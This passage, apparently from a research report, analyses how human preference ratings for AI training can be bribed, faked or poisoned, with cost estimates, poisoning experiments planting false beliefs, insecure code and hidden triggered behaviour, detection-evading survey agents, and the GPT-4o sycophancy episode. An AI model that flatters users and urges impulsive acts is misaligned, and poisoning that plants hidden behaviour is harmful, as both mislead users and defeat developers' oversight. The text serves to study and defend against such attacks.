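The usual alternative to stake weighting and open pools is to hire the raters. A company that hires raters knows who they are, decides what each one sees, and can discard their ratings. This makes their ratings much harder to buy than votes on Steemit or Arbitrum. But it doesn't make the ratings right, and it gives a lot of power to whoever runs the pool.

### Hiring and checking raters

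AI labs usually buy ratings from data companies. Lambert describes a typical small contract as worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks. The lab and the company agree on detailed instructions, and the ratings arrive in weekly batches. The lab expects to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems.

Mercor, a startup that supplies such workers, has every candidate take a 20-minute video interview with an AI system. Contrary Research reports that candidates can retake it up to three times. Mercor pays its contractors more than $2 million a day in total, according to Moneywise, and pays poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*.

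NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how the company collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Two data companies, Scale AI and Translated, hired the raters. Raters of science answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Raters had to explain each choice in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine but not a chatbot.

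Three to five people independently rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). NVIDIA kept the three scores that were closest together and averaged them. If those three differed by more than 2 points, it discarded the comparison. For example, if five raters give −2, −2, −2, −1 and 3, the result is −2, and the rater who gave 3 has no effect on it.

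Many companies also mix in questions with known answers, a standard check according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). Someone guessing on ten such questions with two options each has only about a 5 percent chance of getting eight or more right. These questions can't test matters of taste.

A company can also check raters' written explanations. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected judgments on how AI agents handle private information, using raters from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. An AI model graded every explanation, and the researchers reviewed the work of anyone who had many explanations flagged. If the work was poor, they deleted all of it.

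### Why these ratings are hard to buy

A vote buyer on Arbitrum can find a large block of votes for sale and check on the blockchain how the seller voted, but a buyer of NVIDIA's ratings would first have had to find the right raters. At three ratings for each of 40,476 comparisons, the raters gave about 121,000 ratings, an average of 19 each. If one comparison in a thousand mentioned the buyer's product, a randomly chosen rater would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing it, so the buyer would have had to bribe around 50 raters to reach one who saw it.

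Assigning several raters to each pair makes bribery harder still. If a tenth of raters were bribed and three people rated each pair, bribed raters would have a majority on only 2.8 percent of pairs (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But at least one rater would be bribed on 27 percent of pairs (1 − 0.9³), and under NVIDIA's rules one could be enough to remove a comparison the briber dislikes. If two honest raters give −2 and the bribed one gives 3, the scores are 5 points apart and NVIDIA discards the pair. But if there are four honest raters and they agree, the same bribe has no effect.

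The buyer could save money by paying only raters who had seen the product and preferred it, but those raters would have trouble proving their choices because they go into a company's private database. A screenshot is easy to fake, and a rater could take one and then change the answer. A rater could get around this by sharing their screen live or by handing over their account, as many of Idena's members did.

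Raters also have something to lose. The company has a contract with them, and it can stop giving them work or take them to court. Leaving aside lawsuits and conscience, a rater should refuse any bribe smaller than

chance of getting caught × future pay lost.

A poet who expects to earn another $20,000 and has a 5 percent chance of getting caught faces an expected loss of $1,000. For someone who rates answers occasionally and expects to earn another $100, the same chance makes the expected loss only $5. A rater near the end of a six-week contract may have little future pay left to lose.

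A rater who sells a few ratings and answers everything else honestly may also be unlikely to get caught. Outsiders would be even less likely to notice, because they can't search a data company's ratings the way Li and Palanisamy could search Steemit's public records for bought votes.

### Trusting the people who run the pool

A buyer could bribe one employee who can edit the database or decide whose work to discard, instead of bribing thousands of raters. A blockchain protects better against this because anyone can recount the votes.

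Labs have had more ordinary problems with their suppliers. Lambert reports that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Some have also advertised customers they never worked for. CWA, an American union, describes long chains of suppliers and online platforms between technology companies and the people who do the work. A lab may therefore not know everyone it is trusting.

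Checking and monitoring raters creates its own risk, because the records can leak. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal in April that Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits after a data breach that allegedly exposed contractors' recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of their computers. Such records help a company confirm who its raters are and whether they are working. They could also help someone who wants to buy ratings find people to bribe, and the screenshots might show what those people had been rating.

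Whoever writes the instructions can influence every rating at once. For example, NVIDIA told people rating code to consider whether it had enough explanatory comments. NVIDIA published its guide, so outsiders can object to this instruction, but such disclosure is rare. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

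Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a two-sentence section on crowd workers. It says that Anthropic finds them through data work platforms, that they compare answers and test the models, and that Anthropic expects the platforms to provide fair pay and safe working conditions. The section doesn't state how many raters there are, where they live or what instructions they receive.

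### Whose preferences the company collects

In 2022, OpenAI described InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". They tended to reject prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

Recent pools can still be narrow. People in the United States, Britain and Canada made up 85 percent of the raters for NVIDIA's general questions, but for code the largest groups were in the United States (25 percent), India (20 percent) and Egypt (15 percent). *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several kinds of media, relied on a small group of PhD students and discarded 15 percent of its samples because the students couldn't agree on a winner.

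Some of the high rater agreement that companies often cite as evidence of quality comes from their own filtering. Agreement is commonly measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they agree completely. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after a review that removed, among others, raters who often disagreed with everyone else. The newer dataset reached 0.890 after NVIDIA also dropped outlying scores and the most disputed comparisons. Removing people who disagree raises kappa whether they were careless or had noticed something the others missed. Lena, the rater who spotted an error in a medical answer, could be removed this way.

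Raters may also pick up habits from the company that manages them. Scale AI's raters usually called one answer "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgments. But Translated's raters worked on the multilingual questions, which may have been easier and so produced smaller differences between answers.

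Most people share some biases. Lambert lists preferences for longer answers, certain formatting and answers that agree with the user. If every rater has the same bias, adding more raters to each comparison makes the result look more certain but doesn't remove the bias.

### Raters who have no real opinion

Many raters give an answer without having a real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite sixty years of research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or invent an opinion on the spot. They argue that this is common for the questions about values that matter most in AI training.

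In a test on two RLHF datasets, removing the raters whose answers were most inconsistent reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly cancel out in an average, but these raters' answers leaned in a particular direction. However, the test doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. The inconsistent raters could also differ from the others in background or opinion, and removing them would remove those views too.

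### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters can also pass the work to an AI. The best-known measurements, from 2023, are now mainly of historical interest. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave a summarizing task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and writing style that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model.

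In July 2023, a larger team repeated the exercise on Prolific and estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They then randomly assigned 720 workers to different instructions and restrictions. Asking workers directly not to use AI and showing them the source text as an image they couldn't copy reduced the estimated share who used AI from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. Of 31 workers whose behavior showed almost certainly that they had used AI, only 11 admitted it.

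More recent but less precise evidence suggests that the problem continues. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. This figure counts researchers, so it doesn't measure what share of workers used AI. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

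*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial on Prolific that tracked whether participants copied or pasted text. On a page with an open-ended question, 45 percent did one or both. Some may have had innocent reasons, but one answer included the words "I don’t experience confusion in the same way humans do".

All of these studies involved written answers. A rater who chooses between two short poems has less reason to ask a chatbot than one who compares long pieces of code. A click also leaves less evidence of chatbot use than a paragraph does. This is one reason to require written explanations, though a chatbot can write those too.

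An AI can influence raters even when they make the final decision themselves. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labeled text for subjective qualities, some of them after seeing an AI's suggestion. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels strongly toward the AI's. To limit this influence, *PrivacyAlign* had raters commit to a judgment before they saw an AI's analysis, but they could revise it afterward, so the AI could still influence the final label.

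If many raters consult the same chatbot, its maker could unintentionally gain influence over other companies' models. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. Raters who copied its choices would push the model being trained toward answering like GPT-4.

### AI agents that pose as people

An AI can now do the whole job while posing as the worker. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents a program that takes surveys under an invented identity. It gives answers that fit its supposed age, income and education, keeps track of what it has already said, and makes occasional typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

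Westwood tested the program on questionnaires, not as an account holder on a real platform. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that the result is much weaker than the title of Westwood's paper implies. Companies such as Prolific track people's identities, devices and behavior over time, so such a program would also have to build a believable history. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but later measurements partly support their argument.

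Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested 12 methods of detecting AI on both people they met in person and several AI agents. They kept the five that flagged many agents and almost no people. One looked for unnatural typing, another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, and a third asked questions that reveal more knowledge than people usually have. They then ran the five tests on seven online platforms.

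| Source of participants | Participants | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific participants and the people tested in person could be due to chance. On the other platforms, some failures may have come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers. The tests could also miss people who asked a chatbot for help and typed the answer themselves. Still, the gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is so large that a trainer's choice of supplier clearly matters.

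An expert who knew all the tests did build an agent that evaded them, except for one that the expert didn't try to beat. The agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, and took nearly three times as long as a person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money this way. That is reassuring if the people running such agents just want to earn a few dollars, as Tchernichovski and Jacoby write in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (2026).

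Someone who wanted to influence an AI model wouldn't need to make a profit. The same agent would cost them $5.23 per session after the payment, about as much as bribing an occasional rater in the earlier example, and it couldn't report them to the company. They would still need enough accounts that pass the platform's identity checks, and they would need to know which tests to expect. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep some of their methods secret.

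### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

Companies also collect ratings from people they haven't hired. A ChatGPT user, for example, can give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings cost almost nothing and come from real conversations, but the company doesn't choose the raters or show the same answer to several of them. As in any open pool, some accounts may be fake.

With thumbs-up ratings, the person who asked the question also judges the answer. Lambert mentions a question inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman about whether people should rate replies to their own prompts, since this may encourage flattery. A company can give hired raters other people's prompts, but it can't do that with users who leave thumbs-up ratings.

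OpenAI saw the effects in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day.

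OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple formula shows how this can happen:

total reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score,

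where w is the weight given to users' ratings. Suppose a frank answer has a main score of 2 and a thumbs score of 0.5, while a flattering one has scores of 1 and 2. If w is 0.2, the frank answer wins by 1.7 to 1.2. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.25. The switch happens at 0.4, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

It is unclear how much of the problem the thumbs ratings caused, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time OpenAI had added such a reward, and called using thumbs-up data at all "risky". But in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described thumbs ratings as part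 of how it teaches its models and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. But the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and most of the automated tests looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive response from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

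Nobody had bought these ratings, so making them more expensive to buy wouldn't have helped. Users who had to lock up tokens before rating would probably enjoy flattery just as much. Stake weighting would have changed the outcome only if the largest holders happened to like flattery less. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its expert testers, and hold back a model that behaves badly even when users rate it well.

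## How many ratings must be bought to change a model

The cost of changing an AI model depends on the prices of votes, accounts and bribes, on how many ratings the buyer needs, and on how much those ratings affect the reward model's scores for other answers.

### How much a bought share changes the score

Suppose a share p of honest raters prefers answer A to answer B. A buyer controls a share b of all the voting weight on that comparison and uses it for B. The honest raters hold the remaining 1 − b, so A's observed share is (1 − b)p, and the gap between the two fitted scores is

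gap = log( (1 − b)p / (1 − (1 − b)p) ).

The table uses p = 0.7. The last column assumes that the AI gives only these two answers, that it was equally likely to give either before training, and that training uses β = 3.

| Buyer's share of the weight | A's observed share | Gap between the scores | How often the trained AI gives B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.85 | 7% |
| 10% | 63% | 0.53 | 17% |
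| 20% | 56% | 0.24 | 33% |
| 28.6% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 | 72% |

A buyer who wants B to score higher than A needs more than 28.6 percent of the weight. But a company that earns money whenever the AI gives answer B would benefit from just 10 percent, which more than doubles how often B appears. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice for each comparison, the buyer has no effect until it holds more than 28.6 percent of the weight, at which point the recorded choice changes from A to B.

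The two answers tie when the buyer's share of the weight is b = 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the fraction of honest weight favoring the answer the buyer opposes. To reach a tie, the buyer needs 9 percent of the weight if honest raters split 55 to 45, and 44 percent if they split 90 to 10.

A split of 70 to 30 is realistic for AI ratings. Two raters drawn at random from such a group would agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online compare answers from a public Anthropic dataset, and they agreed with the existing labels 56 percent of the time. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with their raters 63 percent of the time.

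### What it costs to reverse one comparison

A buyer who adds new weight to the votes already cast needs 2p − 1 times the existing weight to reach a tie, or 40 percent of it when p is 0.7. If 14 of 20 equally weighted raters prefer A and 6 prefer B, eight new accounts voting for B produce a tie and a ninth gives B the majority. In a stake-weighted scheme, if holders of 5 percent of all stake vote on the item, the buyer needs new weight equal to 2 percent of all stake to tie and slightly more to win.

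Paying existing raters to switch takes fewer people, because each switch removes a vote from A and adds one to B. Five of the 14 who prefer A would be enough. A buyer who can't tell which raters those are would have to bribe about six of the 20 at random.

The costs below are for reversing this one comparison. As in the earlier example, the tokens are worth $10 million in total and lose 5 percent of their value after the attack. The rental price comes from the Arbitrum election, the account price is for an American phone verification, and the bribes are those estimated for an occasional rater and a well-paid expert.

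| Method | What the buyer needs | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy tokens and keep them | 2% of all tokens | Market price | $200,000 |
| Buy tokens and sell them afterward | 2% of all tokens | 5% loss on resale | $10,000 |
| Rent tokens | 2% of all tokens | 0.15% of their value | $300 |
| Open fake accounts in an equally weighted pool | 9 accounts | $0.26 each | $2.34 |
| Bribe recruited raters | 6 raters | $5 to $1,000 each | $30 to $6,000 |

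None of these prices comes from a sale of AI ratings, so the table is better for comparing methods than for predicting the actual cost. Even if the buyer rents tokens, an attack on stake-weighted ratings costs about 130 times as much as one that uses fake accounts. But $300 wouldn't deter a company that expects to make thousands from the result. Stake weighting offers substantial protection only if the buyer has to purchase the tokens, and a rental market removes that requirement.

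The ranking also depends on how many people vote. The price of fake accounts rises with the number of honest raters and would match the $300 rental at about 2,900 raters per comparison, but few AI comparisons get close to that many. Higher turnout also makes staked votes more expensive to sway. If half of all stake voted instead of 5 percent, the buyer would need 20 percent of the tokens, which would cost $2 million to buy or $3,000 to rent.

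If the same rented tokens can vote on every comparison during the rental period, the $300 also covers all the similar comparisons. Fake accounts can be reused too, though a person or program has to cast their votes. If voters must divide their voting power among items, the buyer has to pay again for each item.

### Why a few comparisons can be enough

A buyer rarely needs to corrupt a whole dataset. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 might compare an answer that mentions a certain brand of running shoe with one that doesn't. If honest raters choose the answer with the brand 500 times, a reward model that treats the mention as a single feature would give it no bonus, since log(500/500) is 0.

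If the buyer reverses 100 of the brand's 500 losses, the count becomes 600 to 400 and the bonus rises to log(1.5), or 0.41. The reward model adds this bonus to every answer that mentions the brand. With β = 3, the trained AI becomes 3.4 times as likely to give an answer with the brand as an otherwise equal one without it. The bought ratings make up 0.1 percent of the dataset. The other 99,000 comparisons contain no information about the brand, so they don't dilute the bought ratings.

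Real reward models don't keep a separate number for each brand. Some of the effect would probably spread to similar shoes, and some would fade on prompts unlike those the raters saw.

In an open pool, where raters choose what to rate, the buyer can use every account or token on comparisons that mention the brand. In a recruited pool, where the company assigns the comparisons, the buyer would have to bribe about a fifth of all the raters to reverse a fifth of the brand's losses. If each rater gives 19 ratings, the average in NVIDIA's dataset, that means more than 1,000 bribes. At $5 each, they would cost only about $5,300, but any of those people could report the scheme.

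Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied the minimum number of reversed ratings mathematically. They focused on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the AI on the comparisons themselves without a separate reward model. In a simplified version, where the model scores answers by adding up weighted features, reversing one comparison always pushes the training by the same amount. That amount depends on how much the two answers differ. It follows that

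number of reversals ≥ total push needed / largest push from one reversal.

The total push needed generally grows as the buyer's goal moves further from what the honest ratings support. This agrees with the shoe example, where twice as many honest comparisons about the brand would require twice as many reversals. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier theory in which attackers who add new comparisons, instead of reversing existing ones, need a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. But that result is about forcing the model toward a complete target behavior, a much larger goal than that of a buyer who cares about one brand.

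A person who chooses what gets compared can change scores without buying any ratings. When Fleisig and colleagues added up to ten copies of a well-chosen rival model to Arena's data, the model they wanted to promote typically rose one to seven places, and at most 15. Combining this with strategic votes and prompts raised a model by up to 45 places in a ranking of 55. In a training dataset, someone who controls which answers raters see side by side would be in an equivalent position.

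### Experiments with corrupted ratings

Work from 2024, now mostly of historical interest, suggested that small shares of bad data could matter. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which corrupting 0.5 percent of the preference data was enough to plant a hidden harmful behavior, and another in which reversing 0.3 percent of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a wider test, PoisonBench, in which the effect had a log-linear relation to the share of data corrupted.

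Random errors do much less damage than bought votes. Wu trained reward models on the Anthropic dataset after randomly reversing between 0 and 50 percent of the labels, and measured the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Reversing 16.3 percent of the labels halved the gap for a model with 86 million parameters, and it took 32.6 percent for a model with 2 billion. The formula gives a similar figure of 24 percent when honest raters split 70 to 30. A buyer who always votes for B would need only 14 percent of the weight to halve the gap, because random reversals partly cancel each other out.

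The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of comparisons with the smallest score gaps, both reward models became nearly useless, but reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left them mostly intact. A buyer trying to avoid detection would probably choose close comparisons anyway.

To see how this affects an AI's answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to pick the best one for each prompt. Wu then scored the picks with a reward model trained on clean data. When half of the labels were reversed, the picks were no better than random. But the corrupted reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

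*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment for open pools. It studied what ordinary users could do by only asking a chatbot questions and rating its answers thumbs up or down. The main tests used a model with 7 billion parameters and mixed the dishonest ratings with ordinary feedback.

| What the corrupted ratings promoted | Corrupted ratings | Result after training |
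|---|---|---|
| False financial news, multiple choice | 100, alongside 10,000 ordinary ones | Chosen 73% of the time, up from 34% |
| An invented animal, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | Chosen 65% of the time, up from 5% |
| Insecure code, open-ended answers | 200 of 2,000 | Appeared in 60% of answers |
| Invented facts, open-ended answers | 5,000 of 10,000 | Appeared in 16% of answers |

The effect depended mainly on the number of corrupted ratings rather than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't counteract the corrupted ratings because it is mostly about other things, as in the shoe example. Attacking a larger dataset therefore wouldn't necessarily cost a buyer more. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so such a test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

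The open-ended results are more reassuring. Asking a model to choose between two statements easily elicits a false belief, but few people use a chatbot that way. In open-ended answers, the invented facts had no effect until the number of corrupted ratings was very high. The insecure code was an exception, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often. Recommending one existing product over another seems more like the insecure code than the invented animal, but the experiment did not test product recommendations.

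The training method also affects how many ratings a buyer needs. Hillel and colleagues mostly used a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When they switched to DPO, they got only about 11 percent in multiple-choice questions and 5 percent in open-ended answers. They call this comparable, but it is a good deal weaker. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied behavior that appears only in response to a hidden signal. They found that corrupting 2 percent of comparisons was enough under DPO in a small model, while corrupting 5 percent through a separate reward model had almost no effect by itself.

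All these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, far below the size of the leading chatbots. Companies also filter user feedback in ways they don't publish. The experiments therefore make it plausible that a few hundred bought ratings could influence a commercial model on a narrow topic, but they don't show that anyone could do it today.

### Finding and removing the bad ratings

Trainers can easily miss corrupted ratings. They usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. In Wu's experiment, reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Statistical tests could detect the damage, but they required either a reference model known to be clean or several training runs.

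Raters may not notice if someone changes their ratings. Wu sometimes showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. They did not object in 91 percent of 200 such trials. So if a dishonest employee altered ratings in a company's database, asking the raters to confirm them might expose few of the changes.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, test a defense that doesn't require finding the false ratings. They calculate how far reversing each comparison could move the model, then remove the comparisons that could move it most or give them less weight. The calculation gives the same result whichever answer won, so an attacker can't change it by reversing the rating.

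They tried this on 160,000 comparisons, 30 percent of them reversed, and measured how far each resulting model was from one trained on clean data. Removal cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attack targeted the most influential comparisons. It helped much less when the attack steered the model toward a chosen target. In that case, removal combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting model gave a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

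The defense also discards honest comparisons, and when the corrupted share was below 20 percent, this loss could outweigh the benefit. The trainer must also guess the maximum number of false ratings in advance, and the guarantee fails if the guess is too low. The defense would probably do little against the shoe company's 100 ratings among 100,000, since those comparisons may not be among the most influential.

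*Users as Annotators* weights unvetted users' ratings by a quality signal based on known differences in ability between models. Such a signal could catch careless users and simple bots, but probably not a user who lies only about the shoe brand.

### Raters who lie without being paid

Some raters have their own reasons to steer a model. Someone with strong political views, for example, might rate dishonestly without being paid if that moved the model closer to those views. Economists call a procedure strategyproof if no participant can get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

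*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that several existing methods for combining raters' preferences fail this test. One example needs only two raters, say Mona, who cares only about warmth, and Nils, who cares only about brevity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on brevity. The method uses each rater's comparisons to estimate what they value, then picks the answer with the highest total.

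| | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mona is honest | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | A |
| Mona pretends to dislike brevity | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | B |

Mona raises her benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 by pretending, and Nils gets nothing. In the worst case, one dishonest rater among many can make the resulting model almost useless to the group.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, a strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by misreporting, can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit. With 20 raters, that is 5 percent. The proof builds on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. In the first case, that rater may want the opposite of what everyone else wants. In the second, both options may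 be bad.

These are worst cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a compromise. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives each quality, then takes the median weight for each quality. If five raters give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. If the fifth rater claims 50 instead, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. The method then chooses the model that does best under the least favorable median consistent with the data. Under certain assumptions, including that every rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, the possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater provides more ratings.

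The median loses accuracy when a few people care a lot about a quality. If three people give it weights of 0, 0 and 9, the mean is 3 but the median is 0, so the method ignores the only person who cares about it. The method also needs many ratings from each person to estimate their values, and the average of 19 from NVIDIA's raters would probably be far too few. Finally, it depends on counting people correctly, because someone with more than half of the accounts controls the median completely, just as someone with more than half of the stake controls the cap in Bittensor's Yuma Consensus.

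*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about ordinary RLHF, which pools all the labels without estimating each rater's values. It proves that the resulting model affects people's welfare exactly as if it answered each question by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice. If raters' honest choices always match their preferences, lying only makes the model less likely to do what they want, so the procedure is strategyproof.

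Their result implies that a buyer with 10 percent of the labels on a question has 10 percent of the influence over the answer. A stake-weighted scheme would draw a random token instead of a random rater. The first table shows a larger effect because it uses β = 3. With β = 1, the trained AI would give A 63 percent of the time, which is A's observed share.

The proof requires that preferences depend on known features in a simple way and that raters see the same mix of questions as later users. Raters who can choose their own prompts violate the second condition. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites earlier work in which raters could gain by misreporting when their preferences depended on circumstances not available to the reward model. The paper warns that raters become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers.

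Drawing a rater at random also has a drawback, because it ignores how much people care. In the earlier example of decorative symbols, the AI would use them 60 percent of the time, although the 40 people with screen readers care far more. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from ignoring such differences has no upper limit. The loss was moderate in the four sets of real preferences they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers would have been worse off than with a model that chose at random.

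Strategyproofness doesn't prevent bribery. It means raters can't get a model they like better by lying, but a buyer can still pay them more than an honest answer is worth to them.

### False reports that agree with one another

Filtering out unusual reports can make a coordinated attack stronger. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* with CoEvalChain, a blockchain system in which participants stake tokens, run standard tests on AI models and report the scores. The system hides each report until everyone has submitted, discards reports far from the median, and pays the most for those closest to it. Because the reports are test results rather than human preferences, honest ones differ only by chance and by details of how participants ran the test.

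The researchers took 100 real scores for one model on a general knowledge test and replaced between 10 and 50 percent of them with the same inflated number. Replacing 10 percent raised the model's final score from 71.90 to 72.70, above a competitor's 72.46. The two models started only 0.56 points apart, and rankings that close take the fewest replaced scores to reverse.

When half the reports were false, the filter kept all 50 false reports and only 10 honest ones, raising the false share from 50 to 83.3 percent.

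Suppose, in a smaller example, that the honest scores are 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and five colluders all report 76. The median is 75, and the typical distance from it is 1, because six of the ten reports are either 74 or 76. A filter that removes anything more than two typical distances away would drop 70, 71 and 72, and the five false reports would make up 71 percent of the remaining reports. The filter removes honest scores as errors because they vary naturally, while the false scores look precise because they are identical.

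The calculated margin of error also shrank as the score moved further from the truth, so readers of the published result would have become more confident in a worse number. Hiding the reports until the deadline didn't help, because the colluders had agreed on their number beforehand. The stake requirement makes each extra identity more expensive, but once the colluders have paid it, the system rewards them for being close to a median they have moved themselves.

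## Ways to make ratings harder to buy

Trainers can't rely on filtering out bought ratings, so they also have to make ratings harder to buy. The available remedies stop different kinds of buying, and several fail if one person can run many accounts.

### Secret ballots

A buyer who can't check how a rater voted has little reason to pay. Encrypting votes isn't enough, because a rater can still show the buyer what their encrypted vote contains. Buterin's *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (MACI) makes such evidence useless as proof of how the rater voted.

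Each voter registers a cryptographic key and uses it to sign their votes. They publish each vote on a blockchain, encrypted so that only an operator, called the coordinator, can read it. Voters can also send an encrypted message that replaces their key with a new one.

Suppose a buyer offers Olga $50 to vote for answer B. She changes her key, then votes for B with the old key and shows the buyer that vote, which doesn't count because the old key is no longer valid. Olga then votes for A with her new key. The buyer sees only encrypted messages, so he can't tell whether she changed her key before casting the vote she sold.

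When voting ends, the coordinator publishes the totals and a cryptographic proof that they are correct. The totals are enough to train a reward model because the loss for each comparison depends only on the total weight behind each answer.

*MACI research problems* (ctrlc03, 2025) explains that the coordinator can't falsify the result or leave out votes. But the coordinator can read every vote, and could tell the buyer that Olga cheated or refuse to publish a result. *MACI v3 Design Proposal* suggests splitting the coordinator's key among several guardians with competing interests, who would combine their parts only after voting ends. A buyer would then need all of them to cooperate during the vote. However, any one of them could block the count.

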